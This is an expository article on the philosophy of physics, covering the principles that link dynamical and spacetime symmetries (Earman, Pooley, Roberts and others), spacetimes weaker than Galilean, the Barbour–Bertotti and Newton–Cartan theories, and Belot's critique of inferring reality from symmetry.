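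Weatherall and March (2025), in *Natural Theories*, give a similar example from electromagnetism. In empty space, Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields are unaffected by a uniform change of scale, even though the change alters the geometry. This extra symmetry generally disappears once the theory includes the charges and currents that produce the fields. So before we discard geometry because one law doesn't use it, we have to check whether another law does.

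### Why a theory should satisfy them

The case for SP2 is close to a proof. Weatherall and March call a theory natural if, roughly, dragging its matter and its geometry together by any smooth rearrangement always turns an allowed history into an allowed one. This is what we would expect if the laws refer only to the matter and geometry that the theory lists. Writing A for all the geometry and P for all the matter, we can then argue as follows:

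1. Suppose the laws allow ⟨M, A, P⟩.
2. Since the theory is natural, they also allow ⟨M, ΦA, ΦP⟩.
3. If Φ is a spacetime symmetry, ΦA = A.
4. So the laws allow ⟨M, A, ΦP⟩, and Φ is a dynamical symmetry.

Step 2 of the argument fails for Belot's particle. The law refers to a point that is in neither list, so that point stays where it is when we drag everything else.

There is no matching proof of SP1. If the laws allow ⟨M, A, ΦP⟩, it doesn't follow that ΦA = A, because the laws may not depend on the part of A that Φ changes. Earman argued for SP1 on grounds of economy. A theory that violates SP1 has more geometry than its laws need, and he wrote that "slicing away this superfluous structure serves to restore SP1".

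Weatherall and March therefore think a failure of SP2 is much worse than a failure of SP1. If SP2 fails, the laws are ambiguous until someone says what else they depend on. A theory that violates SP1 is uneconomical, but there may be practical reasons to keep it, as with electromagnetism in empty space. They think SP1 has more force when the laws include all the fundamental ones. The extra geometry then makes no difference to how anything behaves, so no observation could be evidence for or against it. This doesn't prove that the extra geometry doesn't exist, and Newton could have accepted the whole argument and still believed in absolute rest.

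Earman's diagnosis also applies outside Newtonian mechanics. Bamonti and Gomes, drawing on a 2026 work by Gomes, give the example of an approximation to general relativity that treats a weak gravitational field as a small disturbance of a fixed, flat geometry. The approximation's equations have symmetries that don't preserve the flat geometry, which violates SP1. One remedy is to return to the full theory, in which the geometry isn't fixed.

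### Does geometry only summarise the laws?

Another way to justify the principles is to say that a theory's geometry is nothing over and above the symmetries of its laws. Harvey Brown defends a view of this kind, the dynamical approach, in *Physical Relativity* (2005). He is mainly concerned with special relativity, and he describes its Minkowski geometry as "no more than a codification of the behaviour of rods and clocks". Rods and clocks behave as they do because of the laws that govern the matter in them, and we ascribe to spacetime whatever geometry has the same symmetries as those laws.

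On this view, we should expect the symmetries to match. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold goes further and argues that the principles linking dynamical and spacetime symmetries are true because of what the words mean. If so, Newton's mistake was to call something "geometry" that wasn't. Earman's position allows a more natural account, in which Newton's theory was meaningful but had an unnecessary part.

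Brown mainly objects that the alternative explains nothing. He thinks we should find it amazing that bodies with no forces on them all move in straight lines at constant speeds, even though they can't communicate with one another. He argues that saying spacetime guides them doesn't help, since no known physical interaction would let it do so.

Pooley (2017), in *Fundamentality and the Dynamical Approach to Relativity*, replies that the geometry can explain the symmetries of the laws without acting on matter. Suppose the geometry is a real feature of the world and the laws specify how matter must be related to it. Then the laws will look the same in any two coordinate systems that represent the geometry in the same way, so they will have the symmetries of the geometry, as SP2 requires. Pooley acknowledges that the laws could still have further symmetries if they used only some of the geometry,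 and he regards that as a motive to reformulate them with less geometry.

Pooley, who has written with Brown on this subject, doubts that the symmetries of the laws can explain the geometry of spacetime. To derive the geometry from the symmetries, we first have to identify the symmetries without relying on geometry. We could write the laws as equations in one coordinate system and look for others in which the equations are the same. But the symmetries we find this way can depend on what kind of quantity we take the equations to describe. Pooley points out that for Newtonian gravity, we get the Galilean group if we treat the gravitational field in one way and a larger group if we treat it in another.

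He also objects to laws that say only that some coordinate system exists in which certain equations hold. In a comparison adapted from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, he likens this to explaining where people are in a room by saying they are arranged as if sitting on chairs, while denying that there are any chairs. Pooley thinks the dynamical approach is easier to accept for someone who believes that laws are only the simplest summary of everything that happens. Such a person can look for coordinate systems that yield simple equations, and then take the changes between those systems to be the symmetries. Anyone who thinks that laws govern what happens will probably want some real structure that explains why such coordinate systems exist.

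### Rulers and clocks as physical systems

Sus (2023), in *What spacetime does*, argues that neither side has explained why some symmetries of the laws have to do with space and time. His explanation starts from how we measure geometry. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz pointed out that we can compare lengths in different places only if we can carry a rigid body from one to the other. A ruler that changed length unpredictably whenever we moved or turned it would be useless. So when we measure space with rulers, we assume that the laws governing them are the same in every place and direction.

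Sus generalises this using Wallace's account of measurement. A measuring device is a physical system that starts in a ready state, interacts with a target, and ends in a state that depends on the state the target was in. If we apply a dynamical symmetry, such as a boost of 10 metres per second, to a ship and everything in it, no device on board can register the change.

A device on the shore can detect the boost, because the boost changes the ship's velocity relative to the device. If g is the transformation applied to the target and g′ the one applied to the device, the device registers the combination g′⁻¹g, which applies g and undoes g′. Here the ship is boosted by 10 metres per second and the shore by 0, so the combination is a boost of 10 − 0 = 10 metres per second. If we boost both by another 5, it is 15 − 5, which is still 10. The device registers a relation between itself and the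 target, and this works only if the laws governing both have the same symmetry.

Sus compares this with congruence in geometry. Sliding a triangle across a page changes its distance from the other figures but not its sides or angles. A boost likewise leaves everything inside the ship unchanged but changes the ship's relation to other things. He proposes that the dynamical symmetries with these two features are the ones that define the geometry of spacetime. This supports SP1 for boosts, the case that matters most here. Rulers and clocks work equally well on a steadily moving ship, so the geometry they measure should have boosts among its symmetries.

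Sus recognises that the argument is incomplete and leaves to another paper the full proof that such symmetries behave like congruences. He also mentions symmetries of quantum theory that change an internal property of matter, its phase, by the same amount everywhere. These might not count as congruences, so SP1 may need an exception for them.

### Can the principles fail?

Roberts argues that both principles can fail in modern physics, contrary to Myrvold's claim that they are true by definition. He defines dynamical symmetry differently. In his view, a theory of change needs a standard of the passage of time, and a dynamical symmetry must preserve that standard. It must also correspond to a transformation of the theory's possible states that respects their structure.

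His counterexample to SP1 is a spacetime with an irregular geometry and no symmetries, which general relativity leads us to expect in most realistic cases. A theory of matter in that spacetime still needs a standard of the passage of time. Moving states forward along that standard satisfies Roberts's definition of a dynamical symmetry, but doesn't preserve the geometry, which differs from one moment to the next. Earman's definition instead has us move the matter and leave the geometry in place. Suppose a particle's path bends at noon because the geometry is curved there. If we shift the path an hour later, it bends at one o'clock with nothing in the geometry to explain it, which the laws will generally forbid. Moving forward in time is then not a dynamical symmetry in Earman's sense, so the case doesn't violate SP1.

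Roberts has several counterexamples to SP2, and for each he describes a way to repair the theory:

- A theory may define the passage of time relative to one inertial frame. Boosts then preserve the geometry of spacetime but not the theory's standard of time. The repair is to include the standards of all the inertial frames.
- In the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, the state of a particle on a line is a point (q, p) in a plane, where q is its position and p its momentum. Reversing time turns this into (q, −p), which is a mirror reflection of the plane. The standard definition of the plane's structure distinguishes clockwise from anticlockwise, so the reflection doesn't preserve it, even if spacetime itself has no preferred direction of time. The repair is to count such reflections as legitimate transformations.
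- Imagine an endless row of quantum particles whose spins all point up. The usual set of states contains this one, those that differ from it in finitely many spins, and combinations of these. A half-turn in space would point infinitely many spins down, which takes us outside the set, though space itself is the same after a half-turn. One response is to base the theory on the observable quantities instead of on this set of states.
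- The theory of the electroweak interaction is not symmetric under a reversal of time. If spacetime is, SP2 fails, and we might respond by revising the structure we ascribe to spacetime.

These examples count against Myrvold, since a principle that is true by definition can't have counterexamples. They count less against Earman. Roberts himself concludes that SP2 is a reasonable condition of adequacy, because trying to restore it usually leads to an interesting change in the theory.

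Bamonti and Gomes found a problem with SP1 that no change to the geometry can solve. Suppose two particles start at 4 and 9 metres on a line, exert no forces on each other and keep constant velocities. If we shift only the first particle three metres to the left, so that the particles start at 1 and 9, the laws still allow the resulting history. But this shift increases their separation from 5 metres to 8, and no symmetry of the line changes distances.

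Earman's definition excludes this transformation because Φ has to act on all the matter together. Bamonti and Gomes argue that the exclusion is harmless only when the parts of the theory are coupled, meaning that what one part can do depends on what the other does. If any allowed history of one part can accompany any allowed history of the other, we can transform each part separately without violating the laws. They propose a wider definition of dynamical symmetry that includes such transformations, and under it SP1 fails.

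Physicists use theories with uncoupled parts. In general relativity, they sometimes locate events relative to a set of material fields, called a reference frame, while ignoring both the gravity these fields produce and the laws they obey. We can then rearrange either the frame or the gravitational field, leaving the other unchanged, and still have a solution.

Newton's theory violated SP1 because it had too much geometry, whereas this theory violates it because it has too little interaction. If we add interaction by joining the two particles with a spring, shifting one of them changes the force on both, so the shift is no longer a symmetry. Another option is to put the uncoupled parts in two separate spacetimes, so that moving one part alone would preserve the geometry. Bamonti and Gomes object that a reference frame could then no longer locate anything, because it has to be in the same spacetime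 as the things it locates. They don't recommend giving up SP1, but they argue that it works as a test for surplus geometry only if the theory's parts are coupled. SP2 is unaffected, since moving everything together is still a symmetry.

### From matching symmetries to a single possibility

SP1 and SP2 relate a theory's laws to its spacetime geometry. Neither implies that two histories connected by a symmetry are the same history. A three-metre shift preserves Newton's laws and the structure of both Newtonian and Galilean spacetime, so it satisfies both principles in either spacetime. Clarke could have accepted this and still maintained that God could have put the universe in either of two different places.

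To reach Leibniz's conclusion we also need a premise that philosophers call anti-haecceitism, which Gomes (2022) discusses in *Same-diff?*. It says that two possible worlds can't have all the same qualitative properties and relations and differ only in which individuals have them. Before and after the shift, the bodies have the same distances from one another and the same relations to a geometry in which all places are alike. The only difference is which points of space they occupy. So if anti-haecceitism is true of points of space, the shift doesn't produce a different possible world.

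We need both SP1 and anti-haecceitism to count boosted histories as the same. In Newtonian spacetime, as Gomes notes, being at rest is a qualitative property, so a universe at rest differs qualitatively from one that moves at 10 metres per second, and anti-haecceitism doesn't identify them. We first have to use SP1 to argue for Galilean spacetime, where there is no such property, and then anti-haecceitism lets us identify the two histories. Someone who accepts SP1 but not anti-haecceitism can agree that there is no absolute velocity and still count the histories as two possibilities, in which the same bodies pass through different points of spacetime.

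## Why stop at velocity and not remove acceleration too?

Boosts leave the distances between bodies unchanged, but so does moving everything together at a varying velocity, or turning everything about a common axis. If we drop absolute velocity because comparing bodies with one another never reveals it, the same reasoning seems to apply to absolute acceleration and rotation. Several spacetimes do without them, though absolute rotation is much harder to remove than absolute acceleration in a straight line.

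### Spacetimes weaker than Galilean

The table shows what happens when we remove structure from Galilean spacetime in stages. R is a fixed rotation, and R(t) is one that can vary with time. a is a fixed shift, a(t) is a shift that can vary with time in any smooth way, and f(t) is any smooth relabelling of times that keeps them in order. The names follow Earman's *World Enough and Space-Time*.

| Spacetime | Transformations | What it can still express |
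|---|---|---|
| Galilean | x → Rx + ut + a, t → t + b | Distances at each moment, elapsed times, relative velocities and the acceleration of each body |
| Maxwellian | x → Rx + a(t), t → t + b | Distances, elapsed times, rotation, and the velocity and acceleration of one body relative to another |
| Leibnizian | x → R(t)x + a(t), t → t + b | Distances and angles at each moment, and how fast they change |
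| Machian | x → R(t)x + a(t), t → f(t) | Distances and angles at each moment, the order of moments, and whether one distance is changing faster than another |

In the pack of cards, a boost slides the cards into an even slant. The Maxwellian transformations also let us slide them unevenly, as long as no card turns relative to the others. The Leibnizian transformations let us turn the cards individually too, and the Machian ones also let us change the gaps between them.

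In Maxwellian spacetime, there is no longer a fact about how much a single path bends. We measured the bend by the gap x(2) − 2x(1) + x(0), and a varying shift adds a(2) − 2a(1) + a(0) to this, which can be any number. But the shift adds the same number to every body's gap, so their relative acceleration is unchanged. For example, if two bodies have gaps of 4 metres and 1 metre, shifting only the third card by −4 metres changes the gaps to 0 and −3 metres, which still differ by 3 metres.

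### Why Newton's laws need rotation

Leibnizian spacetime has too little structure for Newton's laws. Suppose the water in Newton's bucket is turning with the bucket and has a hollow surface. We can choose R(t) to turn everything the opposite way at the same rate. The water is now still, but its surface is as hollow as before because the transformation preserves all distances. SP2 fails because nothing in Leibnizian spacetime distinguishes these two histories, yet Newton's laws allow the hollow surface only if the water is turning.

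The missing information also matters for prediction. Suppose the universe contains only two 1-kilogram balls joined by a light spring with a natural length of 1 metre and a stiffness of 9 newtons per metre. At noon the balls are 2 metres apart and this distance isn't changing. The spring pulls each ball with a force of 9 newtons. If the balls are revolving about their centre at 3 radians per second, this is exactly the force needed to keep them moving in a circle, so they stay 2 metres apart. If they aren't revolving, the spring draws them together, and they are 1 metre apart about 0.37 seconds later.

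The distance at noon and its rate of change are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen. We could tell the cases apart by also specifying how quickly the rate of change is changing, but Newton's laws are supposed to predict that.

### The argument from determinism

At a conference in 1975, Howard Stein presented a more general argument about Leibnizian spacetime. Earman adopted it and later gave a version that would exclude Maxwellian and Machian spacetime as well. Weatherall (2018), in *Some Philosophical Prehistory of the (Earman-Norton) Hole Argument*, compares the two versions. Earman's can be put in five steps:

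1. Every symmetry of spacetime should be a symmetry of the laws, as SP2 requires.
2. In each of the weaker spacetimes, some symmetries change nothing until noon and something afterwards. For example, a(t) could be zero until noon and e^(−1/t) metres at t seconds after noon, which begins without any jolt.
3. If we apply this shift to a history that the laws allow, they must also allow the result.
4. The two histories are identical up to noon, but one second later every body is 0.37 metres further along in one than in the other.
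5. The laws and the entire past therefore don't determine the future.

This argument doesn't apply to Galilean spacetime because a shift of the form a + ut can't be zero until noon and nonzero afterwards. If it is zero at two different times, both a and u are zero, so it is zero at all times. Earman concluded that if determinism is to be possible, spacetime needs at least as much structure as Galilean spacetime has.

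Weatherall objects that Stein drew a weaker conclusion and explicitly rejected this one. The two histories contain the same distances and angles at every moment. They differ only in which points of spacetime the bodies occupy after noon, and nothing in the structure of Leibnizian spacetime corresponds to that difference. Stein therefore counted them as one history. He claimed only that laws for Leibnizian spacetime can't be equations that, like Newton's, determine each particle's path. There might still be deterministic laws for distances and angles, although Stein knew of none. Earman's stronger conclusion requires the further premise that any deterministic theory of particles must determine their individual paths.

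Weatherall adds that if we applied this standard consistently, Galilean spacetime would fail too. We can smoothly rearrange the points of spacetime after noon and move the bodies and the geometry with them. Laws that refer only to the bodies and the geometry allow the result, in which the bodies have the same past but later occupy different points. Earman and the philosopher John Norton made this kind of argument famous in 1987 as the "hole argument" about general relativity.

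Earman recognised that Leibniz could reply that the two histories are the same. But he thought Leibniz would then need a description of spacetime that doesn't begin with a collection of points, since beginning with points seems to treat them as real. Weatherall thinks we can use the mathematics without treating points as real. Weatherall's objection seems right, at least as a defence of Leibniz, who denied that places exist independently of bodies and so had no reason to want laws that predict which places bodies will occupy. But anyone who prefers a weaker spacetime has to find new laws for the quantities that remain.

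### Laws for relative velocities

In *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, Earman takes a simple example of such laws from the physicist Carlo Rovelli. It uses a Lagrangian, a function of positions and velocities from which we can derive equations of motion. The laws allow a history if small changes to its paths, with the start and end held fixed, leave the total of the Lagrangian over time unchanged to first order.

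For particles of unit mass that move along a line and exert no forces, the usual Lagrangian is

L = ½(ẋ₁² + ẋ₂² + ẋ₃² + …)

where a dot stands for a rate of change. The equations we derive from it make every particle's acceleration zero. Earman's example instead uses the relative velocities of neighbouring particles:

L = ½(ẋ₂ − ẋ₁)² + ½(ẋ₃ − ẋ₂)² + …

Adding the same shift f(t) to every position leaves this Lagrangian unchanged, however the shift varies with time. With three particles it yields only two independent equations:

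ẍ₂ − ẍ₁ = 0

ẍ₃ − ẍ₂ = 0

Suppose the particles start at 4, 9 and 12 metres, so their separations are 5 and 3 metres, growing at 1 and 2 metres per second. Two seconds later both separations are 7 metres. The particles might be at 4, 11 and 18 metres, or at 50, 57 and 64, because two equations can't determine three positions. Determinism therefore fails if the positions correspond to something real, but not if they are redundant, because the theory is then about the two separations and determines both. Earman doesn't think that every symmetry marks a redundancy, but he accepts that this one does.

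Earman admits that the example is physically uninteresting, since the separations only grow or shrink at constant rates. If we want to include forces and still agree with Newton about relative motion, we need the relative velocities of all pairs of particles. For N particles of unit mass whose centre of mass moves at velocity V,

½(ẋ₁² + … + ẋ_N²) − ½NV² = (1/2N) × the sum of (ẋᵢ − ẋⱼ)² over all pairs

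The left-hand side is the ordinary kinetic energy minus the part due to the motion of the system as a whole. For example, two 1-kilogram particles moving at 1 and 3 metres per second have 5 joules of kinetic energy, and 4 of those come from their shared velocity of 2 metres per second. The remaining joule equals a quarter of (3 − 1)². A Lagrangian that uses the right-hand side as its kinetic energy gives Newton's predictions for all the separations, but leaves the motion of the centre of mass undetermined.

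### The Barbour–Bertotti theory

Nothing can rotate on a line, but in three dimensions we also have to remove rotation to get a theory for Leibnizian spacetime. The physicists Julian Barbour and Bruno Bertotti published theories of this kind in 1977 and 1982.

Their later theory compares two snapshots of all the particles in the universe, taken a moment apart. We slide and turn one snapshot over the other until they match as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is each particle's mass times the square of the distance between its two positions, added up over all the particles. Only the mismatch that remains counts as motion. Once sliding the snapshot can't improve the match, the total momentum is zero, and once turning it can't either, the total angular momentum is zero. (Angular momentum measures the amount of rotation. For a small body moving in a circle, it is the mass times the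 speed times the radius.)

Successive snapshots of the two balls revolving on a spring differ only by a rotation, so the Barbour–Bertotti theory matches them perfectly and counts nothing as having moved. It treats the pair as not revolving, so the spring pulls the balls together. Newton's laws also allow a universe where the balls revolve forever 2 metres apart, with a total angular momentum of 2 × (1 × 3 × 1), or 6 units, but the Barbour–Bertotti theory does not.

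This restriction makes up for the information we discarded. Wallace explains that under Newton's laws the total angular momentum affects how distances change, so we get self-contained laws for the distances only if we stipulate its value. Barbour and Bertotti set it to zero.

Removing durations, as in Machian spacetime, has a similar drawback. We then know only the ratios between the rates at which distances change, not how fast the whole system is changing. Saunders (2013), in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, notes that Barbour's approach requires both the total energy and the total angular momentum to be zero. The energy condition supplies the missing speed, because the positions determine the potential energy and the kinetic energy has to cancel it.

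A bucket can still spin in a Barbour–Bertotti universe if everything else has the opposite angular momentum. The water climbs the bucket's sides because the water is rotating relative to the frame in which the universe's total angular momentum is zero. As Wallace points out, this is close to what Mach wanted. The distribution of matter determines whether something is rotating.

Newton's laws, by contrast, allow the universe as a whole to rotate at any rate. According to Weatherall, it is therefore controversial whether the Barbour–Bertotti theory can adequately replace them. The theory would be false if the universe had a net rotation, but if there is none, the theory would explain why, which Newton's laws do not.

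### Corollary VI

Newton proved a result that makes acceleration in a straight line easier to remove. According to Corollary VI to his laws, if bodies all undergo equal accelerations in parallel directions, they move relative to one another as they would have without those accelerations.

Newton used this result to study Jupiter's moons. The Sun gives Jupiter and its moons almost the same acceleration, so we can ignore the Sun when working out how the moons move around Jupiter. This works because gravity accelerates all bodies in the same place equally, whatever their mass.

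We can see why the corollary holds by dividing Newton's second law by the mass for each of two bodies and subtracting:

ẍ₁ − ẍ₂ = F₁/m₁ − F₂/m₂

If we shift every body's position by a(t), the accelerations of any two bodies both increase by ä, so their difference is unchanged. The forces are unchanged too if they depend only on separations. Saunders proposes taking equations that relate this difference to the forces, one for each pair of bodies, as the laws of motion. Wallace calls the theory vector relationism because it describes the direction as well as the distance from each body to another.

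The directions allow the theory to account for rotation. When the two balls are revolving, they move at 3 metres per second in opposite directions, so their relative velocity is 6 metres per second, at right angles to the spring. When they aren't revolving, their relative velocity is zero. This difference is well defined in Maxwellian spacetime, and Saunders's equations correctly predict what happens in each case. They allow the total angular momentum to have any value. They are also deterministic about relative motions, even though Maxwellian spacetime is one of those that Earman's argument was supposed to exclude.

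Removing linear acceleration carries no such restriction because Newton's laws are symmetric under both shifts and boosts. The position and velocity of the centre of mass therefore make no difference to how bodies move relative to one another. Since initial positions and velocities determine everything that follows, Wallace infers that we can leave the motion of the centre of mass out of the theory. The same reasoning fails for rotation because Newton's laws are symmetric under turning the universe to a new fixed orientation but not under setting it spinning.

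Wallace's reasoning applies to any theory of this type with Galilean symmetries, so he thinks there is something unstable about choosing Galilean spacetime for a theory of the whole universe. Any such theory has a counterpart set in Maxwellian spacetime that makes the same predictions about everything except the motion of the universe's centre of mass, which nobody could observe.

### Did Newton know which frames were inertial?

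Saunders also argues from astronomy that Newton's methods never identified an inertial frame. Newton took the solar system's centre of gravity to be unaccelerated, but the solar system is falling towards the rest of the matter in the universe. Suppose that matter with density ρ evenly fills an enormous sphere and that we are at a distance R from its centre. The pulls of the matter further out than us cancel. The matter closer in gives us an acceleration of

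(4/3)πGρR

where G is the gravitational constant.

The stars of our galaxy accelerate the solar system by no more than about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. But the formula gives a larger acceleration the further we are from the centre of the universe. Saunders calculates that in a universe at least 10³⁸ metres in size, with matter about as dense as it is around us, this acceleration would far exceed the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. The visible universe is about a trillion times smaller, but we don't know how far matter extends beyond it. In an infinite, uniform universe, we could choose any point as the centre and so get any acceleration we liked.

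Newton considered whether some force might push the Sun and planets equally along parallel lines. In a draft of the third book of the *Principia*, he dismissed such a force as "imaginary and precarious" because, by Corollary VI, it would have no observable effect. Saunders replies that if it has no effect, Newton never needed to assume it was absent. Newton's calculations require only a frame that falls freely with the solar system and doesn't rotate. Saunders concludes that the right setting for the *Principia* is Maxwellian spacetime.

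The astronomical argument shows that people successfully used Newton's theory without knowing which frames were inertial. To conclude that there are no inertial frames, Saunders also needs the premise, which he accepts, that only quantities unchanged by a theory's symmetries are physically real.

### Maxwellian spacetime or Newton–Cartan theory?

In a 2014 paper, the philosopher Eleanor Knox also started from Corollary VI but concluded in favour of Newton–Cartan theory. This version of Newtonian gravity borrows from general relativity the idea that gravity is not a force. Instead, a freely falling body follows a straight path through spacetime, and the distribution of matter determines which paths are straight.

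Suppose we drop two pebbles near the Earth's surface, one a kilometre above the other. Each accelerates downwards at about 9.8 metres per second squared. In a frame that falls with one pebble, that pebble's acceleration disappears. We can't remove both accelerations this way, because gravity is slightly stronger lower down. The lower pebble accelerates away from the upper one at about 3 millimetres per second squared in every non-rotating frame. In Newton–Cartan theory, both pebbles follow straight paths, and the paths move apart because spacetime is curved.

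We could instead separate the pebbles' motion into an unaccelerated part, as in Galilean spacetime, and a part due to the force of gravity. According to Wallace, Knox objects that this gains us nothing and that we would have to survey all the matter in the universe to find the unaccelerated part. By contrast, the paths of falling bodies are easy to observe. Knox thinks the structure of spacetime is whatever determines the frames in which bodies free of other forces move uniformly and the laws take their simplest form. When there is gravity, those are the freely falling frames.

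Weatherall (2015) proves in *Maxwell-Huygens, Newton-Cartan, and Saunders-Knox Spacetimes* that the two proposals are closely related. Each Newton–Cartan spacetime corresponds to many Galilean descriptions, which divide the motion of falling bodies differently between inertia and gravitational force. The only spacetime structure that all these descriptions share is that of Maxwellian spacetime. Conversely, if we start with Maxwellian spacetime and add all the paths that bodies could follow under gravity, given how matter is distributed, there is exactly one Newton–Cartan spacetime in which those paths are straight.

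Weatherall takes this to show that Saunders was wrong to deny any preferred standard of acceleration. If we hang a weight on springs in the middle of a cube-shaped frame, the weight stays in the centre when the frame falls freely and moves off centre when something pushes the frame. Maxwellian spacetime alone doesn't determine which paths keep the weight centred, but those paths are fixed once we add gravity. Weatherall thinks the disagreement between Knox and Saunders is only apparent, and arises because Knox includes gravity throughout.

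In 2018 Neil Dewar formulated Newtonian gravity for continuous matter in Maxwellian spacetime. His version represents the facts about rotation by a collection of standards of straightness that agree about what is rotating. This is slightly awkward, since Maxwellian spacetime isn't supposed to contain any such standard. March (2023), in *Maxwell gravitation without reference to equivalence classes of derivative operators*, gives an equivalent theory that refers only to the structure Maxwellian spacetime has. Her equations conserve mass, relate the density to the average acceleration of neighbouring bits of matter towards each other, and determine how the rotation of the matter changes.

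March finds that the models of her theory correspond one to one with those of Newton–Cartan theory if there is matter everywhere. If a region is empty, several Newton–Cartan models can correspond to one of hers. These models describe the matter identically but differ in which paths through the empty region are straight. Weatherall's result avoids this ambiguity because it starts from the paths that bodies could follow everywhere, including through empty regions.

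The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether there are facts about how a body would fall where there is no body. Saunders imagines a universe with a single particle. In Newton–Cartan theory, the particle could have infinitely many different motions, depending on which paths are straight. In Saunders's own theory, there is only one such universe, because motion is always relative to another particle.

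Wallace thinks Knox can avoid these extra possibilities. On Knox's view, a claim that a path is straight is a claim about how bodies would move. If there is no fact about how a second particle would move in the one-particle universe, there is no fact about which paths are straight either. This makes Knox's theory almost the same as Saunders's, but only for someone who shares her view of what spacetime is. Someone who thinks spacetime has its structure independently of matter will still count more possibilities in Newton–Cartan theory.

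### The whole universe and its parts

The right group of transformations depends on the laws and on whether we apply the transformations to the whole universe or only part of it. Suppose we take a history that the laws allow and change it so that Jupiter and its moons sway together to and fro by a thousand kilometres every hour, while the Sun and everything else move as before. By Corollary VI, the moons still move in the same way relative to Jupiter. But Jupiter now sways relative to the Sun with no force causing it to, so the laws forbid the new history. If everything in the universe had swayed together, no relative motion would have changed.

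Wallace works out which transformations of a small system are still symmetries when we take its surroundings into account. Suppose the outside matter gives the system's centre of mass an acceleration g relative to the centre of mass of the universe, and that g is nearly the same throughout the region in which the system moves. If we shift the system by a(t) without changing its surroundings, its acceleration becomes g + ä. The laws still require g, so ä must be zero. This leaves only shifts of the form a(t) = a₀ + ut, so the system has the Galilean symmetries, even though the laws for the whole universe allow the larger Maxwellian group.

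Without gravity or any other force that accelerates all bodies alike, every isolated system would have the same inertial frames. With gravity, the inertial frames differ from place to place. The frames that fall with Jupiter accelerate relative to those that fall with the Earth, but do not rotate relative to them. Which frames are inertial also depends on the size of the system. When we study the Moon's orbit around the Earth, the Sun's gravity determines the inertial frames, and the Earth's gravity is a force within the system. For a small experiment falling down a mine shaft, the Earth's gravity also helps to determine the inertial frames.

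## Does a symmetry of the laws prove that a difference is unreal?

The success of dropping absolute velocity suggests a general rule that two solutions describe the same reality if a symmetry of the laws connects them. Earman calls this the symmetry to reality inference. People who accept it usually also hold that only quantities unchanged by the symmetries correspond to anything in the world. With this rule, we could find out which differences are unreal just by studying equations.

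A symmetry of the laws does not by itself prove that a difference is unreal. Even simple laws have symmetries that connect a body at rest with one that oscillates, or a circular orbit with a long, thin one. Philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition that admits shifts and boosts but excludes these cases. They disagree about what it should be, and boosts fail some of the proposed conditions.

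### Swapping two solutions

Belot counts two solutions as physically equivalent if they are equally good at representing each possible situation. He uses a simple swap to show why not every reshuffling of the solutions can count as a symmetry.

Let u₁ be a solution in which a comet hits the Earth and u₂ one in which it misses. We can define a transformation T that swaps these two and does nothing else:

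T(u₁) = u₂, T(u₂) = u₁, and T(u) = u for every other history u

Applying T twice undoes it, and T always turns solutions into solutions. T is therefore a symmetry by that loose definition, and the inference implies that u₁ and u₂ are equivalent. Since we could have chosen any other pair, the same argument would make all the solutions of every theory equivalent. If one solution fitted the solar system, all the others would fit it equally well, and the theory would predict nothing.

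It hardly helps to require that symmetries be smooth, so that they carry similar solutions to similar solutions. Belot considers three bodies of different masses that attract one another by gravity. Each body has three coordinates of position and three of velocity, so 18 numbers specify a solution. A smooth rearrangement of the 18-dimensional space of solutions can carry one solution to another that looks nothing like it, just as stirring a liquid can carry any drop to where another drop was.

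### Four stricter definitions

Mathematicians and physicists normally use narrower definitions of symmetry. The table lists four that Belot tests, each with a false equivalence that would follow if a symmetry of that kind proved a difference unreal.

| Definition | What it requires | A false equivalence | Are boosts included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | One smooth rule for changing times and positions (or field values), which carries solutions to solutions | Rest and oscillation | Yes |
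| Generalized | The same, but the rule may also use rates of change | Rest and oscillation | Yes |
| Variational | A classical or generalized symmetry that leaves the Lagrangian unchanged | Rest and oscillation | No |
| Hamiltonian | A transformation of states that preserves their energy and the structure that turns energy into laws of motion | Orbits of different shapes | No |

For the first definition, suppose a 1-kilogram mass slides along a line on a spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre. If q is its distance from the point where the spring is relaxed, the law is

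q̈ = −q

and the solutions are q = A cos t + B sin t. Now consider the transformation

q → q + A cos t

Adding A cos t to a path q changes its acceleration to q̈ − A cos t. If the old path obeyed the law q̈ = −q, this equals −(q + A cos t), so the new path obeys the law too. The rule is smooth and uses only t and q, so it is a classical symmetry. Applying it to q = 0 gives q = A cos t. If the inference is valid, there is no real difference between a mass that never moves and one that swings forever.

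The two masses that oscillate on a spring while their midpoint stays still also have a symmetry of this kind. If we add 0.2 cos(πt) to the left mass's position and subtract it from the right one's, the masses stay still, 1 metre apart. Unlike a boost, this symmetry changes the distance between the two bodies.

The equation for the flow of heat along a rod has even more symmetries. In suitable units it is

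∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature above or below some reference value. If u and u₀ both satisfy this equation, so does u + u₀, which means that adding u₀ is a symmetry. For example, adding e⁻ᵗ sin x turns a rod at a uniform temperature into one with warm and cool stretches that gradually even out. We can get from any solution u₁ to any other solution u₂ by adding u₂ − u₁. The same trick works for Maxwell's equations in empty space, so the inference would equate complete darkness with a beam of light.

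Generalized symmetries, which Emmy Noether introduced early in the twentieth century, include all the classical ones, so they keep these counterexamples and add others. When a planet orbits a fixed Sun, its energy, angular momentum and Lenz–Runge vector stay constant. The vector points from the Sun towards the nearest point of the orbit. The corresponding symmetry changes an orbit's shape and orientation but not the length of its long axis. It can turn a circular orbit at the Earth's distance from the Sun into one that ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 times that distance. A planet on either orbit takes a year to go round, but on the second it receives 361 times as much sunlight at its nearest point as at its furthest.

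Requiring a symmetry to leave the Lagrangian unchanged helps with the wave equation, because adding an arbitrary solution no longer counts as a symmetry. But Belot reports that variational symmetries still connect any two motions of the mass on a spring. The requirement also excludes boosts, because the Lagrangian includes kinetic energy, and boosting a resting 1-kilogram body by 10 metres per second raises its kinetic energy from 0 to 50 joules. We could relax the definition to allow changes in the Lagrangian whose total over a history depends only on how the history starts and ends. Boosts would then count again, but so would adding an arbitrary solution of the wave equation.

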